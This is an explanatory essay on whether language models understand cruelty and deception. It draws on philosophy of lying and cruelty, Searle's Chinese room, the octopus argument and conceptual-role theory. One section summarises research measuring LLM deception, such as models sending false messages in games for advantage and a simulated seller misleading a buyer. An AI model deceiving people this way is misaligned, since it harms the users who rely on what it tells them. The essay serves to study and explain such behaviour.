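# Whether a language model can understand cruelty and deception, and what that understanding consists in

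## What cruelty and deception are, and what understanding them could mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers turn these networks into chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. In early training, a model learns mostly from human writing, which includes a great deal about cruelty and deception, in novels, court judgments, scripture and advice columns. Today's models discuss both subjects with ease, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the models understand them. Some of the disagreement is about the machines, and some arises because "cruelty", "deception" and "understanding" each have more than one meaning. A small family scene helps to separate these meanings.

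A family's dog is at the vet for the night. The older of two brothers knows this, but he tells the younger one that their parents have given the dog away because of him. The younger boy believes it and starts to cry, and the older one stands there and watches.

### Deception and lying

The older boy has lied, on almost any definition philosophers have proposed. The most widely accepted one, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be hiding there. The prisoner lied, even though his statement happened to be true. The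 same would apply to the older boy if his parents had given the dog away that afternoon without telling him.

A liar doesn't have to succeed, either. In strict usage, though, a person has deceived someone only if they have caused a false belief. If the younger boy hadn't believed his brother, his brother would have lied without deceiving him. Everyday speech and much writing about AI use "deceive" more loosely, so a message can count as deceptive even if no one believes it. In this looser sense, to deceive is to cause, or try to cause, a belief one takes to be false. Lying is one way to do this. It means asserting something one believes is false in order to deceive.

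A person can also deceive by saying something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers that her former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter. The older boy could have paltered too by saying, "The basket's empty, and Mum was furious about what you did to her shoes."

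Suppose instead that he says nothing. His younger brother finds the empty basket and concludes that the dog has gone for good, and the older boy lets him think so. On the standard definition this isn't a lie, because he has made no statement. Whether it is deception is disputed. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held in 1977 that one can deceive by omission, by allowing a false belief to form or continue. They also counted keeping a truth from someone as deception. Critics reasonably object that having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from thinking it is Riga, and that only the second is a mistake. The objection has less force in the silent brother's case, because the younger boy does end up believing something false.

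The other dispute is over whether deception must be intentional. If the older boy had misheard his parents and really thought the dog was gone, his brother would have formed the same false belief. Chisholm and Feehan would still call this deception. Many others count only intentional cases as deception, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief whether or not on purpose. Philosophers also disagree about whether lying requires an intent to deceive. Suppose a guilty witness facing overwhelming evidence says "I did not do it" and expects no one to believe him. Several philosophers call that a lie, and infer that lying does not require this intent. *Lying and Deception* (Fallis 2010) mentions a possible reply, that the standard definition, which does require it, may still capture the kind of lie philosophers mainly care about.

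These arguments are mostly about edge cases when applied to people, but intention is a central question for machines because it is unclear whether a language model has intentions at all. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoid this problem by borrowing a definition from research on animal behaviour, where the same difficulty arises. Under this definition, deception occurs when one party responds to a signal as its usual meaning warrants, that meaning is untrue, and the sender benefits from the response. In their experiments, a model plays a game with two options, chooses A, and then writes to the other player. A message announcing B counts as deception only if misleading the other player could serve the model's goal in the game.

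In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure deception by its effect on the listener. In one of their simulated conversations, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and they measure how far the buyer's beliefs about the house are from the facts after each thing the seller says. The score doesn't depend on what the seller was trying to do. Functional definitions like this one let researchers run experiments without first settling what goes on in the model's "mind". But they also imply that a moth with bark-coloured wings deceives the bird that flies past it. Whether a model ever meets the stricter definition, which includes beliefs and intentions, depends partly on what happens inside the model.

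### Cruelty

The lie is only part of what is wrong with the scene. The older boy also made his brother miserable and stood watching.

The sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, in *On Cruelty*, called cruelty "the very extreme of all vices" and admitted that he couldn't see a chicken's neck wrung without distress. He thought cruelty was most extreme in people who kill without hatred or gain, just to enjoy watching a man die in anguish. He also considered anything beyond a plain death cruel, even in lawful punishment, whatever the executioner felt about it.

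The political theorist Judith Shklar, drawing on Montaigne, defined cruelty in *Putting Cruelty First* (1982) as wilfully inflicting physical pain on a weaker being in order to cause anguish and fear. Taken literally, this definition excludes what the older boy did, since he never touched his brother. Shklar later included emotional pain, but treated it as secondary. *Naturalizing Cruelty*, by Mayes, discusses at length Victor Nell's work on the evolution of cruelty, which gives physical and psychological pain equal weight. Nell defined cruelty as deliberately inflicting either kind of pain on a living creature, sometimes with indifference and often with delight, which easily covers what the boy did.

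In *The Case for Animal Rights*, the philosopher Tom Regan distinguished cruelty that involves delight in suffering from cruelty that involves indifference to it. Sadistic torturers are cruel because they enjoy the suffering they cause. Regan pointed out that causing suffering is not enough, or dentists would be cruel. Other people seem to feel nothing where one would expect pity or mercy. Regan called their cruelty "brutal", though "indifferent" is the plainer word. This second kind is easy to overlook. Regan (1980), in *Cruelty, Kindness, and Unnecessary Suffering*, acknowledged that he had missed it in an earlier treatment, and the passage he quoted there from John Locke, about children who torment young birds and butterflies "with a seeming kind of Pleasure", is about enjoyment. In the dog story, the older boy may be enjoying himself or feeling nothing, and Regan would call him cruel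 in either case.

*Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* (2022) defines cruelty as a disposition to take delight in inflicting suffering, the trait that psychologists study as "everyday sadism". By that definition, a boy who felt nothing might be callous or cold, but neither he nor his act would be cruel. On this theory, cruelty also belongs primarily to people and only secondarily to their acts, which are an unreliable sign of it. That seems right about the story at least, since one bad evening doesn't make the older boy a cruel person.

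Nell holds that a cruel person must be able to attribute mental states to the victim and must want to bring some of them about, so a cat playing with a mouse isn't being cruel. Mayes objects that a definition like this settles in advance that only humans are cruel, a question that should be left to research. Other critics of Nell cited people who hoard animals and seriously harm them without clearly meaning to. Knowing that a victim has moral standing is different from knowing that the victim has a mind, and according to the 2022 theory people can be cruel without properly understanding that standing.

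Unlike a cat, the older boy understood exactly what he was doing, in one ordinary sense of the word. He could choose the dog only because he knew what his brother loved, and he added "because of you" because he knew what guilt would do to him. Calling the act cruel both describes and condemns it, which makes cruelty what philosophers call a thick concept, though Mayes and the 2022 theory both leave moral wrongness out of the definition.

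Cruelty and deception can each occur without the other. Suppose the parents really have given the dog away because of the younger boy's allergy, and the older boy breaks the news early to see him cry. Everything he says is true, but the act is as cruel as before. Or suppose the dog is already home, hidden under the stairs as a surprise for the younger boy's birthday, and his brother tells him a harmless lie, that it is still at the vet. Still, cruelty and deception often occur together, and Shklar attributes to Montesquieu the view that dishonesty matters less because it offends against truth than because it helps cruelty.

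Cruelty and deception also differ in what it takes to describe them. One can describe a deception completely by listing who believes what, and who wants whom to believe it. A description of cruelty must also mention suffering and someone's attitude to it, whether pleasure or indifference. So if a mind without feelings could master one of these concepts more fully than the other, deception seems the better candidate. One of the main disputes is whether such a mind's understanding of cruelty would be incomplete.

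### Four meanings of "understanding"

People who say that a language model understands cruelty, or that it can't, may have any of four things in mind.

The least demanding kind of understanding is using the word correctly. A competent speaker calls the older boy's behaviour cruel, doesn't call the vet cruel for putting a needle in the dog, and isn't confused by "a cruel wind". Children learn much of this early, using "mean" for "cruel".

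Many of them couldn't explain why one is mean and the other isn't. Explaining why a case falls under a concept requires understanding which features matter and how changing them would affect the verdict. For example, the verdict might change if the older boy believed what he said, or if he said it to frighten his brother into shutting the gate after a car had nearly hit the dog. Someone who can answer questions about such changes in cases they have never met before knows more than how to use the words.

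Another kind of understanding is knowing what it is like to be treated cruelly or deceived. The younger brother knows what cruelty is like, and he would know it even if he had never heard the word "cruel". But being deceived feels no different from believing anything else while it lasts. That night the boy feels loss and guilt. When the dog comes home tomorrow, he will find out what it is like to have been lied to.

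Last, someone may mean being moved, as Montaigne was by the suffering of chickens. Here that would mean feeling pity for the boy, anger at his brother, or the urge to cut in and say where the dog is. Regan described the indifferently cruel as people unmoved by the suffering they inflict, as if they were unaware of it or "failed to appreciate it as suffering". It is hard to say whether that describes a failure to understand or a failure to care. A philosopher who thinks that real understanding of cruelty includes being moved by it will say that failing to care is a failure to understand. One who thinks people can understand cruelty without being moved by it will point to Regan's "as if", which leaves open that the indifferently cruel recognize the suffering and don't care.

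These four usually occur together in people, which is why one word covers them all, but a person can have some without the others. The younger brother knows what cruelty feels like but couldn't explain it. A family court judge who had a happy childhood might explain it very well. Some people who were bullied as children know what it feels like and still feel nothing when they see it happen to others.

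None of the four is the same as a disposition to be cruel or to deceive, meaning a standing tendency to do it when the occasion arises. A good detective can spot a lie, say what gave it away and predict the next one, and may be scrupulously honest at home. Her knowledge of lying serves to catch liars. One bluff in an interview room wouldn't change that, since a disposition shows itself over many occasions. A novelist goes further and produces the stuff. He writes the older boy's speech to his brother, chooses the detail that will hurt most, and has deceived no one, because he doesn't intend his readers to believe it. (He could abuse the form: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a novelist who wants readers to take the book for a true story in disguise, and that would be lying.)

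A con artist observes people as closely as a detective and listens to them as closely as a novelist. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a con artist in a cheap bar tells his mark, as if joking, that he drinks there because he's a billionaire. He hopes the mark will conclude that he really is rich and is hiding it. This clever lie requires a fine sense of what the mark will infer. The con artist differs from the detective in using that sense to deceive.

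A person can be moved by suffering and still be disposed to cruelty. Montaigne couldn't bear the cry of a hare in his dog's teeth, yet in the same sentence he called the chase a violent pleasure. Pity probably still restrains most people most of the time, so being moved is less independent of the disposition than using the word "cruelty" or explaining it is.

A language model asked for a short story can write the older boy's lines, and those lines may be the same whether the model resembles the novelist or the con artist. To tell which it resembles, researchers look at how the model behaves across many situations and, increasingly, at what happens inside it. Interpreting either kind of evidence requires some knowledge of how developers make these models.

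### Inside a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers gather a vast body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this prediction with the actual next token. Suppose a passage runs "He watched his brother cry and felt", and the next word is "ashamed". The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "ashamed". If that probability was 0.02, the error is about 3.9; if it was 0.2, the error is about 1.6. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

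Nobody has to label the passages about cruelty during this stage. Anything the model learns about cruelty, it learns because that makes the next word easier to predict. The brother feels ashamed in some stories and pleased in others, and picking up from the preceding pages what kind of boy he is helps the model predict which.

The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Given the start of the older boy's lie, it may go on lying as the boy, and given the first lines of a child psychologist's article, it continues writing like a psychologist.

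Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically start by training the model to predict the answers in sample conversations where an assistant responds as they would like. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, people or other models or automatic checks score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After this the model normally answers as one character, the Assistant, who is meant to be helpful and honest and to refuse certain requests. Because post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced, what the base model learned about how con artists talk can survive in a model whose Assistant doesn't talk that way.

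Researchers examine a model's activations to see what it has learned. At each step of processing, the network turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, that depend on the context. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that stands for something, such as the speaker's anger, and that the model uses to produce its output. A pattern that appears when speakers are angry but doesn't affect the output would not be a representation.

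Each list of numbers is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which one concept varies. If the concept is harmfulness, texts about harmful acts lie further along the line than texts about harmless ones. To find such a line, researchers often run the model on a few hundred harmful texts and a few hundred harmless ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

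A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept off the activations. It usually multiplies each number in the list by a separate weight, adds up the results, and outputs "harmful" if the total exceeds some threshold. Researchers then test it on texts it wasn't trained on. If it still works, the activations contain information in an easily readable form, but this may not be the information the researchers had in mind. For example, a probe trained on stories like the one about the dog could be responding to the crying. A successful probe also can't show by itself that the model uses the information.

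Researchers test whether a direction affects a model's output by steering, which means adding the direction, scaled up or down, to the activations while the model is running. If adding the harmfulness direction makes the model describe an innocent story as harmful, then the direction affects its judgements. Strong steering can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, so careful experimenters vary the strength and compare the result with the effect of adding random directions. They also have to choose what to measure. Steering that changes whether the model calls the older boy cruel might not change how it treats the person it is talking to, so that has to be tested separately.

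## The view that text gives only the appearance of understanding

A current chat assistant given the story of the two brothers will call the older boy cruel and explain why. Sceptics accept this, but they hold that a system could produce every word of that answer without understanding any of it, and that a language model is such a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) quotes cognitive scientists who think models "don't know anything" in the human sense. Some of the sceptics' reasons would apply to any computer program, and others only to a system that learns from text.

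### The Chinese room

The most general argument comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's program could infer this too, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle disputed the claim, which he called "strong AI", that such a program literally understands the story.

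Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. He follows rules in English for matching symbols from one batch with symbols from another, by shape alone, and for choosing which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they take what he hands back as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

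The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The thought experiment is meant to support the second step. Searle also used further premises to argue for a wider conclusion, that running a program is never enough for understanding. He argued that a program consists of formal operations, which depend only on the shapes of symbols. Thoughts have content, meaning that they are about something, such as a hamburger, and he held that formal operations alone never produce content. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He believed that brains understand because of their biological powers, and that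 whether another material could have the same powers was a question for science.

Suppose someone passes the dog story into the room in Chinese and asks whether the older boy was cruel. The man follows his rules and hands back characters that mean "Yes, he picked the thing his brother loved most." He knows what cruelty is, but his knowledge contributes nothing to the answer because he has no idea that the symbols are about children or a dog. He also has feelings, and they make no difference either, so Searle's objection isn't that the thing in the room lacks them.

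Unlike Schank's program, language models have no handwritten rules, and most of what they do is multiply and add. But Searle insisted that nothing in his argument depended on the details of Schank's program, and the man could in principle do the multiplication with pencil and paper. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly that many multiplications per token, so at one a second he would need about 3,000 years for a single token.

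That figure gives some support to critics who distrust the intuition behind the second step. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. They agreed that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought it used the wrong kind of computation. In their view, the brain transforms lists of numbers rather than applying rules to symbols, and this description also fits a neural network.

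The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Every part of the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concluded that the system couldn't understand Chinese either, because it was only a part of the man.

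But the man might be running a mind that isn't his own. The philosopher David Cole imagined the people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be Searle's, and his memories and opinions would have no effect on them. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone with different beliefs from Searle, so his failure to understand them is no evidence that nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions ChatGPT as an example of such a "virtual" agent. When a user asks an assistant about the older boy, the reply comes from the Assistant, and its apparent opinions aren't those of the chips running it, so whether the Assistant understands anything is a separate question from whether the chips do.

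Searle thought such replies begged the question. The only reason to suppose that the man contained a second, Chinese-speaking mind was that he gave the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. Searle added that a stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody credits it with understanding. Both points are fair, but they show only that his critics hadn't proved that anything in the room understands. Searle claimed to have proved that nothing in the room does, but Cole's questions show that this doesn't follow from the man's not understanding.

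On Searle's view, good behaviour would be no evidence that a model understands. When critics asked how he knew that other people understood anything, if not from their behaviour, he replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand. He thought a program could produce the behaviour without it. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) cites Searle and holds that language models only simulate understanding. He proposes to judge them by whether they behave as a moral person would, consider the relevant facts and accept correction. Someone could use those criteria to decide whether a model should advise parents without settling whether Searle's argument is right.

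Searle argues that giving the program a camera wouldn't help either. The man in the room would receive more symbols, without knowing that they came from a camera. By this argument, a model that watched a video of the younger brother crying would understand no more than one that read about him. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many of today's models do process images and sound. This doesn't affect Searle's argument, but it may matter to sceptics who object specifically to learning from text.

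### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known objection to the idea that a system can learn meaning from text alone in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intentions, or what speakers are trying to get across. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn the intentions.

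"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this view with two people who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how each islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander while posing as the other. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the islander, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't offer useful help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with bears and sticks.

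The islanders might also have written to each other for years about their children. The octopus would learn that "he cried" often comes soon after "his brother told him", and that "poor thing" is a good reply, without ever having met a crying child. A model that learned only from text has never met one either. It has read vastly more than the octopus, including how novelists describe the younger brother's face and what advice columnists tell his mother, but it gets only the words and not the crying children the writers had in mind.

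Bender and other colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots". Some readers take this to mean that models learn only which words go together. Freire and colleagues consider that a misreading. They say the phrase describes how models learn, without the contact with the world and other speakers that gives human language its meaning.

The bear example makes this argument testable. If a system without meaning is bound to fail in an emergency, then a system that copes is evidence against the argument. Current assistants, when told about an angry bear and a couple of sticks, give sensible advice, starting with not running. Models now handle much harder tasks too. Keller and Eisenmann describe how models came close to perfect scores on tests of language understanding, and how researchers then wrote harder tests that newer models soon mastered. In 2025 models reached gold-medal level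 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants face new problems every year.

A defender of the octopus argument can point out that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model's training text includes safety leaflets and bear-attack survivors' stories, which already contain the advice. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about meaning, but the defender has to give up the claim about performance. If enough text makes up for never having seen a bear, it may also make up for never having seen a child cry, at least for answering questions. The defender then has to say, like Searle, that something is missing even when the answers are good.

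The argument also depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Philosophers who think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words will say that text contains much more meaning than Bender and Koller allowed.

### Reference through a community of speakers

Even if meaning depends on the world outside the text, a model's words may still be connected to that world. Nobody alive has met Montaigne, yet people can talk about him. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained this by a chain of use. Montaigne's contemporaries used the name for him, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached people who know him only from books. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies this idea to AI. On its account, the word "Paris" is about Paris because of how people have used the name, regardless of how a neural network processes the symbol.

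Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) make a similar case in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* A model's training data is text, but people wrote that text, often about things they had seen, and this history may be enough to connect the model's words to the world. In one of their examples, a woman called Lucy picks up the name "Peano" from people who use it for the mathematician. Her only belief about him is false, but when she uses his name she still refers to him, not to whoever fits that belief. If Lucy can do this with so little knowledge, a model's ignorance of crying children doesn't show that its words "crying child" are about nothing. The same goes for the octopus, since it picked up the word "bear" from people who used it for bears.

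*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that reference depends on things outside the speaker's head, but argues that the speaker's intentions matter too. Kripke himself thought that a new speaker who picks up a name has to intend it to stand for whatever her source used it for. If a model has no intentions, the name's reference is not passed on to it. How serious this objection is depends on how much such an intention involves. A toddler who learns "dog" from her parents hardly plans what the word will refer to. If she only has to keep using the word as they do, it is less obvious that a model falls short.

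Still, referring to something requires much less than understanding it. Lucy refers to Peano but knows almost nothing about him. The words on a "Beware of the dog" sign refer to a real dog, but the sign understands nothing. The account is also most convincing for names and for words for kinds of thing, such as "dog". Calling an act "cruel" also condemns it, and a chain of past uses could link the word to the right acts without explaining what is wrong with them. So Mandelkern and Linzen remove one reason to deny that a model can understand "cruel", but they give no reason to think that it does.

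### The facsimile problem

Even if a model's words refer, it could correctly say that the older boy was cruel without thinking about the boy at all. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Freire and colleagues describe it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

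The roadmap starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is underlying knowledge, and performance, which is its use on particular occasions. With people, competence usually explains performance. If a family court judge handles a hundred difficult cases well, we naturally infer that she understands them, but a model might do equally well because it has read a hundred similar judgments.

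The story of the two brothers is a poor test of understanding because a model could put together "that was cruel, because he made his brother feel guilty" from what people have said about nearly identical cases. Older children have long told younger ones terrible things about the family pet, and parents have written about it at length.

A less familiar version would be more informative. Suppose the dog has died at the vet's, and the older boy, who knows this, tells his brother that it is coming home tomorrow because he wants to watch his brother's face when their parents break the news. Nobody is crying and the younger boy is delighted, but the lie is at least as cruel as the original act. A model that had merely learned to associate cruelty with tears would probably miss this. The tester could then vary the story. The verdict should change if the older boy has misread a message from the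 vet and believes what he says, but not if only the dog's breed is different.

Tests like this can't rule out imitation, because nobody can check trillions of training tokens for similar cases. But the more varied the cases a model gets right, the less plausible it is that it memorised the answers. The choice of cases also matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models beat non-experts on ready-made moral cases, but several did worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the important facts. Researchers can also look inside a model to see what it uses to reach its verdict. Such evidence bears on the facsimile problem but not on Searle's objection, which would apply even to a model that never made a mistake and had never seen a similar case.

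Some sceptics argue that testing is unnecessary because training only rewards a model for predicting the next token, so memorised patterns must explain what it does. Keller and Eisenmann reject this as a misconception about optimisation. A simple goal can require a complicated method, such as working out what the older boy wants. Whether a given model does this remains an open question, which can't be settled from the training goal alone.

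The roadmap addresses a practical risk, that a model which has learned the right answers to familiar cases may go wrong in an unfamiliar one when someone is relying on it. According to UAB, the university where one member of the team works, the team thinks proof of moral competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale. UAB gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision where this would matter.

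They also point out that a model can answer from contradictory moral standpoints. It might condemn the older boy to one user and, when another user asks for the case in his defence, describe the lie as harmless teasing that toughens children up. This alone doesn't show that the model fails to understand cruelty, since a good barrister could do the same. But the barrister also has her own view, and it is harder to say what would count as the model's.

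### Moral words and answering for oneself

Some philosophers think that to mean anything at all, a speaker must be open to being asked to defend her views. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in his later work that words get their meaning from their place in shared activities, such as warning, joking and consoling, which he called language games. Robert Brandom developed the related idea that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Other people can challenge it and ask for reasons, and if the reasons are bad, they stop treating the speaker as entitled to it. Brandom calls keeping track of each other's commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

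*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) uses both philosophers to argue that a language model produces sentences for this game without playing it. People decide whether its sentences are correct or justified, and answer for the consequences. The argument is about language in general, but it seems strongest for moral words. When the dog comes home, the younger boy will say, "You lied to me." His brother can deny it, make an excuse or apologise, and whichever he does, the family will hold him to it. If he apologises and does the same thing a week later, they will believe him less next time. Children learn much of what they know about the words "lie" and "mean" in exchanges like this one.

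An assistant that has misled a user can write a better apology than the older boy can. But unlike him, it has no reputation in the family to lose, and it can't make amends next week. If the user wants someone to take responsibility, she has to complain to the company.

Wittgenstein also distinguished following a rule from behaving in line with one. A machine can print correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means being answerable to others who can say when one gets it wrong. Fenoglio concludes that no behaviour could show that a model has standing in a language game. Standing is a position among other people, like being a witness or a guardian, and an ability test can't detect it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

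Models are arguably already answerable to people, since developers score their answers during training and users correct them in conversation, often successfully. Fenoglio would reply that people are still doing all the assessing. But that is also roughly true of a two-year-old, who begins to grasp the word "mean" well before anyone holds her responsible for what she says. Her parents do expect her to become responsible and raise her accordingly, which may be the relevant difference. That is a difference in how others treat her, though, and it doesn't obviously explain what she has grasped at two.

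Fenoglio thinks understanding is a status that people have within a practice, so looking for it inside a machine is a category mistake. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability can accept everything he says about apologies and still ask whether the model can tell a cruel act from a kind one and explain the difference.

If understanding is an ability, none of these arguments shows that a model can't have it. The octopus was supposed to reveal its ignorance by failing, but the language models that came after it mostly haven't failed. Imitation remains a serious possibility for any particular answer, but researchers can investigate it. Searle's premise that formal operations never produce content is harder to answer. His critics haven't refuted it, but his thought experiment doesn't prove it either, and no experiment on a model could count against it. The sceptics have a stronger case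 when they say that a model which has only read about crying children lacks something the boy's parents have, and that nobody can hold it to an apology when it writes "I'm sorry".

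## The view that understanding lies in how concepts are organised and used

The octopus argument assumes that a word gets its meaning from a connection to something in the world. According to a rival account, conceptual-role theory, a concept gets most of its meaning from its connections to other concepts and from how a thinker uses it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) uses this theory to answer the octopus argument.

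Piantadosi and Hill use the postage stamp as an example. Most people picture a small square of paper, but a country could make its stamps from clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use a dab of scent. People recognise all of these as stamps, though nobody has thought of every possible stamp in advance. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "stamp" can't come from the things the word applies to. The examples share a role: someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will arrive. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, nobody had to learn separately that they could buy stamps with a card.

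Cruelty has no typical appearance either. It can be a flogging, a whispered sentence or, in one version of the dog story, a piece of good news. What a person considers cruel also changes when related concepts change. Someone who learns that lobsters feel pain can start to worry that boiling them alive is cruel without needing a new definition of cruelty.

Physics has a clearer example, which Piantadosi and Hill take from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation *force = mass × acceleration* relates its three terms to one another but doesn't define any of them, and people can reason with it without knowing what mass ultimately is. In the same way, having the concept of cruelty would mean having an internal state with the right connections to suffering, intention, helplessness, blame and excuse.

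Piantadosi and Hill think a model can pick up such connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. But Piantadosi and Hill think only examining a particular model's internal states can show whether it has picked up the connections.

### Changing one fact at a time

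The connections become visible when a single fact in the dog story changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change to the story | Has the older boy lied? | Was he cruel? | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| He misheard his parents and believes the dog has gone | No | Only if he wanted the tears or didn't mind them | Lying depends on his belief, cruelty on his attitude to the suffering |
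| The younger boy has just rung the vet and isn't fooled | Yes | He tried to be | The intention remains, but the suffering is missing |
| The younger boy tells the older one the same story | The younger boy has | The younger boy was, but less so | The older boy is less helpless and can easily check |
| A bigger child threatens to hurt the older boy unless he says it | Yes | The bigger child was, mainly | Fear is an excuse, and it moves most of the blame |
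| The brothers are rehearsing a scene for a school play | No | No | Neither boy believes it, and nobody is hurt |
| The dog is a spaniel, not a terrier | Yes | Yes | The breed has no connection to either concept |

People will argue about some of these verdicts. Regan would call the boy who didn't mind the tears cruel, while the 2022 theory of cruelty as delight would not. Such disagreements are a problem for conceptual-role theory. If every connection helped define a concept, Regan and his opponents would have different concepts of cruelty and would not be arguing about the same thing. Piantadosi and Hill avoid the problem by allowing a concept to grow richer gradually. People meant something by "water" long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and they kept the concept when they found out. So a model could have much of the concept of cruelty and lack the rest, as a six-year-old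 does.

Defenders of the theory also have to decide how far a concept's role extends. Calling the boy cruel leads most people to further conclusions, such as that he owes his brother an apology, and leads many of them to step in. If the role covers only the conclusions, a text predictor could learn all of it. If it includes stepping in, acting is part of the concept, and a system that draws every right conclusion but does nothing would have an incomplete grasp of cruelty.

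Pock, Ye and Moore, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, distinguish two meanings of "morality": a system of values, and the wider conversation in which people argue about such systems. They think models learn the conversation, since a model can answer the same moral question as a religious fundamentalist, a libertarian or a hedonist would, even if it holds none of these positions itself. They also ask whether Alex in *A Clockwork Orange* understands morality after the authorities drug him so that he feels sick at the sight of violence. The treatment taught him nothing about excuses or intentions, so he would presumably feel just as sick watching a surgeon operate.

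A more basic objection is that structure alone can't determine what a state is about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* illustrates this with the word "and". Anyone who accepts "A and B" may infer A or infer B, and anyone who accepts A and accepts B may infer "A and B". An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, but an electrical panel doesn't express a thought. By the same reasoning, a network might contain states that relate to one another as suffering, intention and blame do, without any of them being about suffering.

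This is a problem for anyone who thinks meaning is only structure. It is less serious for a large network of concepts than for a single switch, because very few other things have the same structure as everything people say about suffering, needles, vets and guilt. A role theorist can also accept Mandelkern and Linzen's point that a model's words come from people who used them to refer to real things. Piantadosi and Hill leave room for this, since they treat reference as one part of a concept's role, and one that matters only for some concepts.

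### What people know about colours they have never seen

On this view, the octopus knows something about bears but not what they look like, which is one part of the concept. People blind from birth are in a similar position with colour, and psychologists have studied what they know about it.

Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and can reason about the causes of an object's colour, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age even share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. Similarly, Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues in which a language model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of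 colour, meaning which colours are close to each other.

Blind people's knowledge of how animals look has gaps. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared what blind and sighted adults knew about the size, shape, colour and texture of animals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group ranked bears as larger than cows. This is probably because people often mention how big elephants are but seldom compare a bear with a cow. Blind people's knowledge of colour is similarly uneven. They agree with sighted people more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured things whose colour has no function, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*.

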